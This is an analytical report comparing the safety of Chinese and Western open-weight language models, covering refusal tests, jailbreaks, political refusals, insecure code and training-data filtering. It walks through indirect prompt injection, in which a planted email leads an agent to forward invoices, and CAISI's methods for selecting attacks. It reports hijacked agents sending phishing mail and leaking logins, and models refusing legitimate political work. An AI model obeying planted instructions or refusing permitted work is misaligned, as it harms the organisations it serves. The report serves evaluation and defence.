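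These models may still have refused some of the tasks, and the versions CAISI used may have differed from the public ones in other ways. The evidence is therefore indirect, but it suggests that on hacking tasks much of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from filters, which an open-weight developer can't include in a download. SaferAI's comparison has the same problem. The weights of Opus 4.7 aren't public, so SaferAI must have used a hosted version, and some of the refusals that stopped its benchmark may have come from Anthropic's filters.

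One fair alternative would be to compare hosted services with each other. Z.ai told Reuters that it screens risky requests and monitors what GLM-5.3 does, so its service may block some tasks that the model does not refuse when run outside it. CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's service, and warns that results on those services might differ, especially for safeguards.

Closed services also have weaknesses. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers can patch these, but a closed service that did well in tests may later refuse fewer harmful requests if the company loosens its filters. A downloaded model stays the same until someone changes it.

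Closed models also differ widely. In *A Safety Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested five models with the same procedure. On standard safety benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave safe answers about 92 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 88 per cent. Under deliberate attack, GPT-5.2's worst-case rate of safe answers was 82 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8, from China, and 4 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, from the United States. The most and least robust models in the test were both American. Only one of the five, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, had public weights, so the study does not compare open-weight developers with each other either.

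Ma and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on refusal rates alone. In their tests of image generators, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 refused more often than Google's Nano Banana Pro. But when Seedream's filters failed, it tended to produce very harmful images, while Google's model often altered the request to make the picture milder. Under attack, Google's model stayed safe in 54 per cent of cases and ByteDance's in about 20 per cent. Text models can differ in the same way. For example, a model may rarely refuse but leave out the dangerous details.

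### Open-weight models compared with each other

The best way to judge how developers train their models is to run the downloaded weights of several Chinese and Western models on the same requests without any filters. CAISI did not include a Western open-weight model in its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 because it aimed to compare GLM-5.2 with the leading models of each country, and the leading American models are closed.

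Mistral's test comes closest to this, since it covers five open-weight models, though Mistral ran it and ranked first. OpenAI's pre-release study of gpt-oss adds some evidence about an American model. The table combines both with the independent results. A dash means none of these tests covered the model for that kind of request.

| Open-weight model | Openly harmful hacking requests | Hacking tasks with no stated bad purpose | Dangerous biology |
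|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Refused most (CAISI) | Refused none (CAISI, SaferAI) | Refused some (CAISI); refused no dual-use tasks (SaferAI) |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Refused 87% (Mistral) | Refused none of 13 (Help Net Security) | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Refused 94% (Mistral) | Safeguards did not stop it (UK AISI and CAISI) | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Refused 51% (Mistral) | Refused occasionally (UK AISI) | – |
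| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Refused 84% (Mistral) | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Refused 96.6% (Mistral) | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | – | Refused none (OpenAI) | Refused the written test on biological threats (OpenAI) |

The middle column shows the clearest pattern. The Chinese models rarely or never refused hacking tasks that came without a stated bad purpose, and the same was true of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the only American open-weight model with an entry in the table. So this behaviour is not limited to Chinese models, although CAISI's and SaferAI's results make it look that way.

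This comparison is limited because OpenAI used competition puzzles and simulated networks, which a model may reasonably take for exercises, while CAISI's tasks involve real flaws in Chrome. gpt-oss was also much weaker at hacking, so its willingness did less harm than GLM-5.3's.

Developers may differ most on biology. gpt-oss-120b refused the questions in OpenAI's written test, whereas GLM-5.2 answered many of CAISI's sensitive questions. But the two tests had different questions and different testers, and the American models that did better in CAISI's test had filters. CAISI could settle this with a fairly simple experiment, by running its private sets of hacking requests and biology questions on gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. All three are free to download, and CAISI already has a procedure for running downloaded weights.

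## Risks to the organisations that run these models

If a hospital uses an open-weight model to sort its email, an outsider might manipulate the model into acting against the hospital, the model might write unsafe code or refuse ordinary work on some subjects, and patients' data might reach someone else. The hospital has little reason to worry about how often the model refuses harmful requests, because its staff aren't asking for help with attacks.

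A model can be dangerous in a criminal's hands and still serve an honest organisation well, or the other way round. GLM-5.2 never refused to develop an exploit for CAISI's testers, but it was hard to hijack, so it could make a fairly good email assistant. A model that refuses every request for ransomware may still send a company's invoices to a stranger because an email contained an instruction to do so. Refusal training mostly teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, and a request like "forward this folder to the accountant" doesn't look harmful.

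### Agent hijacking

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to summarise the week's emails, and one email, sent by an attacker, tells the assistant to forward the invoices to an outside address. The software adds each email to the model's input, so the model receives the manager's request and the attacker's instruction as one stream of text and must rely on its training to determine which to follow. If it follows the attacker's instruction and has permission to send mail, it forwards the invoices, and the manager may see only the summary. CAISI also calls this indirect prompt injection.

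On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST, agents that ran on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

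NIST's announcement gives the ratio between the hijacking rates but not the rates themselves. They could be 1 and 12 per cent or 5 and 60, and a company would react quite differently to each pair. The announcement also gives no separate hijacking figure for gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the test. That figure would have helped to show whether the difference arose because DeepSeek trained its models less carefully against planted instructions or because the closed American services had filters that a downloaded model lacks.

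The announcement was also political, and in it Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason for some caution, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 ten months later were much more favourable to a Chinese developer, which suggests that its testers report what they find.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid an attack in one of these and checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. For each combination of four tasks and three hiding places, they first tried 31 published attacks on a separate set of scenarios and kept the one that worked best against the model. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the final test.

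Developers could train a model to ignore these attacks because they are public, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI is cautious about this result because the automated test covered only one task and one place to hide an attack. The closed models also had their developers' filters switched on, as in CAISI's refusal tests.

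The other open models in CAISI's assessment were also Chinese, so the best comparison of Chinese and Western open models is still Meta's test of three small models, in which Alibaba's did worst. GLM-5.2 may do better than any of them, but nobody has published results for all four on the same test.

### Political refusals and bias

A news agency that uses a Chinese model to draft social media posts may find that the model refuses to write about a protest in Hong Kong. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case. The benchmark mainly measures whether a model will help spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets, but as a control it also included requests for posts about claims that were critical of China and had a factual basis. All the Chinese models except GLM-5.2 complied with these requests 55 to 78 percentage points less often than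 with matched harmless claims.

These refusals can make a model look safer than it is. A model that refuses all political posts will also refuse to spread propaganda, so it will score well on the main benchmark. The refusals protect the public from propagandists, but they also prevent the news agency from using the model for its work.

Western models varied widely on the main test, in which Quelle and colleagues measured how often a model neither repeated a state-backed claim nor made it more harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed this in 91 per cent of its answers and Mistral's Ministral 14B in 9.3 per cent. The Ministral models made the claim more harmful in more than 60 per cent of answers, often by inventing details. Honest publishers have reason to worry about this too, since the models may also invent details in ordinary work such as press releases.

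*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The Chinese models refused much more often when the place was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government. In Chinese, the models more often deflected the question instead of refusing it, which a customer might not notice.

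Liu and colleagues note that the overall gap in political refusals between American and Chinese models depends on which models they include. They also can't show that Chinese regulation causes the pattern, because developers differ in their data and training methods too. Still, general caution would not explain why the country's name matters so much.

Models can also slant the answers they do give. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The figure comes from a set of "politically sensitive questions" (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025), so it doesn't measure how often the models repeat such narratives in ordinary use.

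An organisation that hosts a model itself would want to know whether this behaviour is in the weights or in the developer's service, and the evidence is mixed. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China with those of a group of mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1 differed from the group in all ten categories, but the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American subjects, no model stood out. The paper measures how much answers differ from mostly Western ones, so a different comparison group could have changed the result.

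Amazon may run R1 with its own settings, so the audit doesn't prove that the weights are neutral. Two other studies suggest they aren't. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies one pattern of activity in DeepSeek-R1 and one in Qwen3 that are linked to the Chinese government's positions. To check the link, the researchers turned each pattern up or down while the model answered neutral questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square in 1989.

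Self-hosting R1 doesn't stop it from refusing some politically sensitive requests. The security company CrowdStrike ran the full model without any filters around it, and its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases. Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then replied that it couldn't help.

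Most organisations will rarely have a request refused. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) puts DeepSeek's refusal rate between July and September 2025 at 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, and these were questions about social issues rather than routine office work. GPT-5 refused less often. But a human rights group or a newspaper would encounter refusals far more often than these averages suggest.

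### Security of the code the models write

CrowdStrike's main finding was about the code that R1 did write. The researchers gave it 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of an opening instruction that described whom the code was for. These included a government organisation, a financial institution in Tibet and no customer at all. They sent each combination five times, and another model graded the code for security flaws. A human checked 85 of the grades and found about 91 per cent of them correct.

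When the prompt did not describe the customer, 19 per cent of R1's answers had serious flaws. When the prompt said the work was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike correctly describes this as a relative increase of almost 50 per cent, although the difference is only about 8 percentage points.

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad example, since it gives no figures for most other versions. Some arithmetic supports this suspicion. Each version produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 flawed answers, against 47 or 48 for the baseline. If both had the same true rate, a gap at least that large would turn up in about one comparison in 70. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, one or two would show a gap this large by chance.

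However, CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several prompts that mention Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet. Effects limited to subjects that are sensitive in China are unlikely to be due to chance.

The LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes several approaches to repeating the finding, none of which produced a noticeable effect. The closest copy of the original tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers per task for each prompt type. The resulting 100 answers per prompt type are too few to reliably detect a rise from 19 to 27 per cent.

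The replication's grader also rated about 85 per cent of R1's answers insecure even without a trigger, so a trigger could not raise the rate much. gersonkroiz, who admits to having no security background, suggests that the tasks may have been too hard or the grading instructions poor. A commenter who read the code thought it really was that insecure. If so, the code R1 writes without a trigger is a bigger risk to companies than any effect of the word "Tibet".

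Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) extends the question to newer models. The American defence contractor compared code the models wrote for a US federal agency with code they wrote for no specified user. The agency code's vulnerability score was 130 per cent higher with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 per cent higher with MiniMax M2.5 and 5 per cent higher with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was the same with Kimi K2.5, and 18 per cent lower with Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model in the test.

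These results vary too much to support a general claim about Chinese models. Booz Allen nonetheless recommends banning them from government and critical infrastructure. It found no proof that anyone had inserted flaws deliberately, and it says that Kimi "performed best overall". The company also sells the kind of testing that it urges the government to use.

The technical appendix raises further doubts. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. It tried 27 descriptions of the customer on five models, so if the scored answers were evenly spread, there were fewer than eight per combination. The descriptions included harmless controls such as a restaurant and a football fan club, but the headline figures compare the federal agency only with a prompt that names no customer, so they can't show whether the government mattered or whether any extra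 detail would have changed the code.

It is plausible that any irrelevant words in a prompt, not just political triggers, can make a model's code less secure. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines how typos and rephrasing affect the security of code from Chinese and Western open models. *The Language of Security* (2026) treats prompt wording as a way for organisations to get safer code. If such small changes matter, a study of political triggers needs to show that the triggers do more harm than equally irrelevant words.

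Booz Allen's refusal test is better designed. The testers wrote coding requests from American agencies in two versions, one about China and one about Russia, such as a tool to detect the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon or Russia's Cozy Bear. Refusing only the China version would suggest political bias rather than general caution about security work. Booz Allen claims the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", but this conflicts with its own chart. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, the chart's refusal rates ranged from 8 per cent for DeepSeek to 80 per cent for MiniMax, with Claude at 2 per cent.

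Two outside experts gave Fox News different opinions of the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought that the evidence didn't justify the study's stronger claims and that the prompts were unnatural, since a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding assistant who they worked for. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was "probably not that large in practice". He also said that a coding agent reads the files it works on, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it, so this information can reach the model even if the user doesn't mention it.

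Heim and CrowdStrike think it unlikely that the developers planted such triggers on purpose. CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. This explanation, which nobody has confirmed, would also apply to a Western developer that trained strong political views into a model. Uren mentions Grok's flattering answers about Elon Musk as a sign of what imposed opinions can do.

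### Where the data goes

When employees use a hosted service, everything they type goes to the developer's servers, along with any files that an agent reads for them. The developer may store this material, and anyone who has power over the developer or breaks into its systems may obtain it. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed online, containing chat histories and secret keys, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). The exposure was due to carelessness, which could happen at a company in any country.

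If an organisation downloads the weights and runs them on its own server, its prompts stay on that server. This is why Samm Sacks, in the argument reported by Semafor, cares about who operates the server rather than who made the model. A bank could run a Chinese model in its own data centre without sending DeepSeek or Alibaba any customer records. If it rented the model from a cloud company such as Amazon, Amazon would receive the data.

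Many small firms can't afford the servers needed to host the largest models themselves. When a developer offers a model as a service before releasing its weights, customers who want it right away have to use that service. For GLM-5.4, that means sending data to Z.ai.

Sacks's argument covers only data sent to the developer. A hijacked agent running on a company's own server can still email the customer list to an attacker.

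### What the developers' cards mention

Among the model cards compared earlier, only Meta's card for Muse Glimmer gives a hijacking rate, though OpenAI's card for gpt-oss includes a related test. None of the cards for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 warns customers that the model may refuse work on Taiwan or Tibet, or reports how often its code contains security flaws. The omission on politics may be deliberate, since a developer that must satisfy the Chinese internet regulator would find it awkward to describe these effects as a defect. But Alibaba has already published a definition of politically sensitive topics for its guard model, and could tell Qwen3.8 users whether the main model follows it.

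## Which safety measures last once the weights are public

The value of a developer's safety work depends partly on how much of it remains once others can download and alter the model. The table lists the main measures from least to most durable.

| Measure | Included in the download? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| System-level filters and monitoring | No | A new host starts without them |
| Guard model | No, it is a separate file | A host can leave it out |
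| Refusal training | Yes | Someone alters the weights |
| Removal of hazardous text from the training data | Yes, as missing knowledge | Someone supplies the knowledge |
| Not publishing the weights | There is no download | The developer changes its mind, a thief gets the weights, or a rival publishes a similar model |

UK AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for people with the weights, and CAISI warns that anyone hosting an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards.

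A refusal rate in a model card therefore describes the file the developer uploaded on release day, whichever country the developer is in. Mistral Large 4's lead over GLM-5.3 in Mistral's tests, for example, is weak evidence of how copies altered by criminals behave. Many honest users change models too. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models derived from its Qwen family, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Even if Alibaba published a refusal rate, that rate would not cover these derived models.

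The rate still matters to people who use a model as released. A teenager who asks a homework app about self-harm can't change the weights, and if the app's maker hasn't changed them either, the answer depends on the model's original training.

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Developers can also remove hazardous text from the data before training. If a model never learned how to make a virus more infectious, an attacker gains little by training it to refuse less.

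In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, one on the full dataset and the others on filtered versions of it. The work was a collaboration between EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, UK AISI and the University of Oxford.

The filter first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. About 92 per cent of the documents passed and were kept. A small classifier then reads the other roughly 8 per cent and removes those that look hazardous. For example, a news report about a hospital outbreak might contain several of the listed terms, but the classifier should let it through. The filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

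The team tried a strong and a weak version. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The weak version used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it removed about 5 per cent.

#### Testing for missing knowledge

To check whether the knowledge was gone, the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, such as virology and gene editing. The questions are harmless, but people who know the answers probably know some of the dangerous material too.

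Such tests are easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, it measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, without showing the options together.

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the second version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the first version, though a method that suppresses knowledge after training did slightly better there. Filtering caused no measurable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

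The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best protections added after their original training. Further training on unrelated text, which a company might do to adapt a model for legitimate use, did not restore the knowledge either.

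Three hundred million tokens is not much by the standards of AI training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can retrain a model could also train it for longer. They think finding good text would be harder. The harmless question set and its documents cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

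#### What an attacker can put back

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. Filtered models answered 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, both with and without the abstract in the prompt, and did well when they had the abstract. An AI agent that can search the web could find such papers by itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not understand the paper, and chatbots are good at explaining papers.

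The team got better results by adding a second protection, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Models with both protections mostly failed to use the abstract, but no model withstood further training combined with the text in the prompt.

The models were also small and had no chat training. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it retains. It is also unclear how much vaccine researchers and other legitimate scientists would lose, because the team left virology and medical genetics out of its general knowledge tests on the grounds that they overlap too much with the hazardous subjects.

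Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. In two other 2025 studies discussed by O'Brien and colleagues, Maini et al. and Li et al. removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. This may be because a model needs rare, precise facts to help with a virus but can insult someone or write a scam email using ordinary language. Filtering can't replace refusal training for harassment or fraud, even if that training is weak after release.

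### Why hacking is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on biology, and it would probably do less against hacking. They argue that it worked because hazardous biology consists of exact facts from a small share of documents. A coding assistant can do without those documents, but a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack a program as to write one. For example, it has to understand how software manages memory both to exploit mistakes and to avoid making them. If a developer removed everything about security flaws, the model might write less secure code for paying customers.

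According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* card, all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training. Filtering the pretraining data might have lowered the model's starting point, but it couldn't have removed what the model learned from practice. Practice is also much easier in hacking than in biology, because a model can run an attack on a test machine and find out within seconds whether it worked, whereas biology experiments need a laboratory.

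An attacker can also supply the missing information more easily. The code and fixes for many programs are public. When GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for Epoch AI, the fixes contained most of the information it needed about the flaws. This resembles the test in which O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract in the prompt, where the filter didn't help.

Tencent and Moonshot AI have tried another approach, reducing the offensive hacking skills of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. How long this lasts depends on how they did it. If they suppressed skills the models had already learned, O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest an attacker could recover those skills fairly quickly. If they left hacking exercises out of training, an attacker would have to supply them, which takes more effort but is possible, as Z.ai showed with its own model.

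### Which developers say they filter

O'Brien and colleagues cite Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as companies that had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data by August 2025. None of them explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. In the gpt-oss card, for example, OpenAI names the filters it used on hazardous biological material but gives no figures.

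OpenAI's worst-case study doesn't answer the question either, because OpenAI published no comparison between the altered gpt-oss and an unfiltered copy. With a web browser, the altered model did about as well as o3 in biology, so it was still capable despite the filter, but an unfiltered copy might have done better.

In Meta's tests of hazardous biology knowledge, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Kimi K3 all scored between 84 and 90 per cent. Models can raise such scores by guessing from the wording of the answers, and Google may have aimed its filters at other material. Still, Gemma would probably not have scored 86 per cent if it lacked most of this knowledge. If Google or Meta did try to remove it, most of it seems to have remained.

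The cards for GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 do not mention filtering. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in The Batch, lists training data and methods among the details Alibaba has not disclosed about the hosted version of its flagship. The companies may filter without writing about it. They must already have the tools to do so, because China's standard for public chatbots requires them to filter out illegal content. Filtering out hazardous biology as well would take little extra computing, but the standard gives them no particular reason to do it.

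CAISI's biology questions can't settle the matter, because a model with filtered training data might answer just as willingly and be wrong.

### What the licences require

A licence is the developer's other means of influence after release. MIT and Apache 2.0, the two most common standard licences, let anyone use, change, share and sell a model, with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright notice. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers have adopted more restrictive licences after a year in which many of them used MIT or Apache.

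The most unusual new condition is in the licence Z.ai published with the GLM-5.3 weights. Companies that sell access to the model as a service must pass Z.ai's security review before using it commercially if they and their affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months. *GLM-5.3*, an article on an Italian technology site, notes that the rest follows the MIT licence almost word for word, and that Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under plain MIT.

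Moonshot AI sets a much lower threshold of $20 million for Kimi K3 and requires a separate agreement instead of a security review. The newsletter Interconnected observes that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this threshold. Qwen's Community License for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has no revenue threshold and also covers companies that sell AI assistants for coding or office work. eWeek and Forkast report a $50 million threshold for the flagship Qwen3.8.

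| Model | Licence | Who needs the developer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | MIT | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Own | Hosting businesses above $10 billion in revenue |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | MIT | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Own | Hosting businesses above $20 million |
| Qwen3.8, flagship (Alibaba) | Own | Hosting and work-assistant businesses above $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | Own | All hosting and work-assistant businesses |
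| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Nobody |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |

Mistral released Mixtral under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in 2023. In 2024 it released Mistral Large 2 under a licence that allowed research but required a separate agreement for commercial use.

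Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier Gemma models, banned the uses listed in a separate policy. Google dropped that ban with Gemma 4 by switching to the Apache 2.0 license, which has no list of banned uses. *Gemma 4* (2026) presents Apache 2.0 as a well-understood standard that makes the models easier to build on. Losing the ban makes little practical difference, since someone planning a crime was unlikely to obey the earlier terms.

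#### Whom a licence can bind

If Amazon wants to offer GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers, Z.ai can ask what filters Amazon will run, how it checks accounts and how it handles abuse, and can refuse approval if the answers are poor. Amazon has lawyers and a reputation to protect, so it would probably comply. A licence can therefore restore some of the system-level safeguards missing from the download, at least for customers of the largest hosts.

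It's unclear whether Z.ai will use the review like this. The licence lets Z.ai decide the review's scope and method, as long as they are reasonable, and a company could use that power to keep out competitors. Alibaba and Tencent are also above the threshold. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", though the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law does define. A small hosting firm with a large investor may not know whether the clause applies to it.

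The threshold also leaves out most hosts. A specialised hosting company with 200 million dollars in revenue can offer GLM-5.3 without filters, and a fraudster can become its customer. Moonshot AI's threshold would cover that company, but Moonshot's licence requires only an agreement and doesn't mention safety. None of these licences combines a security review with a low threshold, which would do the most against misuse.

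The clauses do little to restrain people who run a model only for themselves. A gang that uses Kimi K3 on its own machines to look for flaws in a hospital's software isn't selling access to the model, so it doesn't need Moonshot AI's agreement. It does break the condition that users must obey the law, but that condition is unlikely to deter people who already plan to commit a crime. Moonshot AI would also have to find the gang before it could sue.

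A company that fails Z.ai's review can still offer GLM-5.3 Flash or GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released under the MIT license in June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). According to the Italian article, by 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full GLM-5.3, which has the security clause, about 94,000 times.

### Holding back the weights

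A developer that doesn't publish a model's weights, as with Z.ai's GLM-5.4 so far, keeps every safeguard it has.

A short delay is a much weaker measure. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, so defenders had eleven days to prepare.

A developer can also publish a weaker model and withhold its strongest one. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which the company says can run on a laptop after compression, is useful to many people and presumably less useful to an attacker than the flagship. But it is hard to know which abilities the smaller model has kept, especially if the developer infers them from the model's general weakness, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer's hacking skills.

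Withholding weights hinders some safety research. UK AISI lists safety research among the benefits of open weights, and some of its staff depend on them for their work. Researchers can't use a chat window to find out how a model stores dangerous knowledge.

The protection also depends on other developers. If Z.ai never publishes GLM-5.4 but a competitor releases an equally capable model in the spring, attackers will use that one. One company's decision may delay attackers by only a few months, although defenders can use that time to fix flaws. Z.ai can also publish GLM-5.4 later, when its hacking ability is less exceptional, but it cannot withdraw GLM-5.3.

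## Does less documentation mean less safety?

Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 has three hacking scores and no refusal rate. A user can treat the missing figure as a warning about the model or merely as missing paperwork. The argument for treating it as a warning has four premises:

1. Chinese open-weight developers disclose less about safety than Western ones.
2. A developer that discloses less has done less safety work.
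3. Less safety work leads to a model that behaves less safely.
4. A model that behaves less safely at release causes more harm.

Therefore, Chinese open-weight models are less safe.

The premises only need to hold as tendencies, but a chain of tendencies is weaker than any single link. Correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect one). Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between disclosure and safety work, 0.6 between safety work and behaviour, and 0.5 between behaviour and harm. If disclosure is connected to harm only through these steps, the correlations multiply:

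0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

Squaring this gives about 3 per cent, the share of the differences in harm that disclosure would account for. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how three fairly strong links can combine into a very weak one.

The answer also depends a lot on what "less safe" means. A school that runs a model exactly as published mainly cares how the model behaves, so it can ignore the fourth premise, but someone worried about ransomware gangs needs all four.

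### Do Chinese developers disclose less about safety?

The model cards support this premise, since the three Chinese cards lacked nearly everything on the seven-item checklist, while the two American cards included almost all of it. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a much larger count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found a published safety result for 31 of them. Only nine of those results were available by launch.

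The counting rules partly explain the low share. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis didn't apply a flagship model's result to the model's other sizes. A company that publishes a model in six sizes and tests only the largest therefore gets credit for one release in six. SemiAnalysis warned against using the shares as a safety ranking, because the companies name and divide their models differently. It gave no figures for American companies for comparison, and Google or Meta might not do especially well under the same rules.

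But the firm was right to ignore general assurances. DeepSeek's general document on its models mentions safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but a customer can't tell from it how any particular model performed.

Mistral is the obvious objection to a Chinese–Western divide. Two scorecards include it, along with several of its Chinese competitors.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other American universities, scores companies on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover areas such as training data, computing power, the model's properties and how people use it after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for the latest edition, from December 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that a model can perform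 well while its developer discloses little, and vice versa.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. Its 37 indicators fall into six areas. Reviewers grade each company in each area, and the institute converts the grades into points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside reviews of those tests. "Current harms" includes scores on safety benchmarks, privacy and publicly reported incidents. "Information sharing" includes published rules for the model's behaviour, but also whether the company signed the Seoul commitments and answered the institute's survey.

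The table gives the scores for developers that mainly publish open-weight models. Neither index includes Moonshot AI.

| Developer | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | F | C- | D |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
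| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Among these developers, Mistral ranks last on both indexes, and DeepSeek scores one point higher than Meta on transparency. Stanford (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral from 55 to 18. Stricter indicators explain some of the drop. Mistral also stopped preparing its own report for the index, so the researchers collected its disclosures themselves, as they did for Alibaba and DeepSeek. They may have missed documents that a cooperative company would have pointed out.

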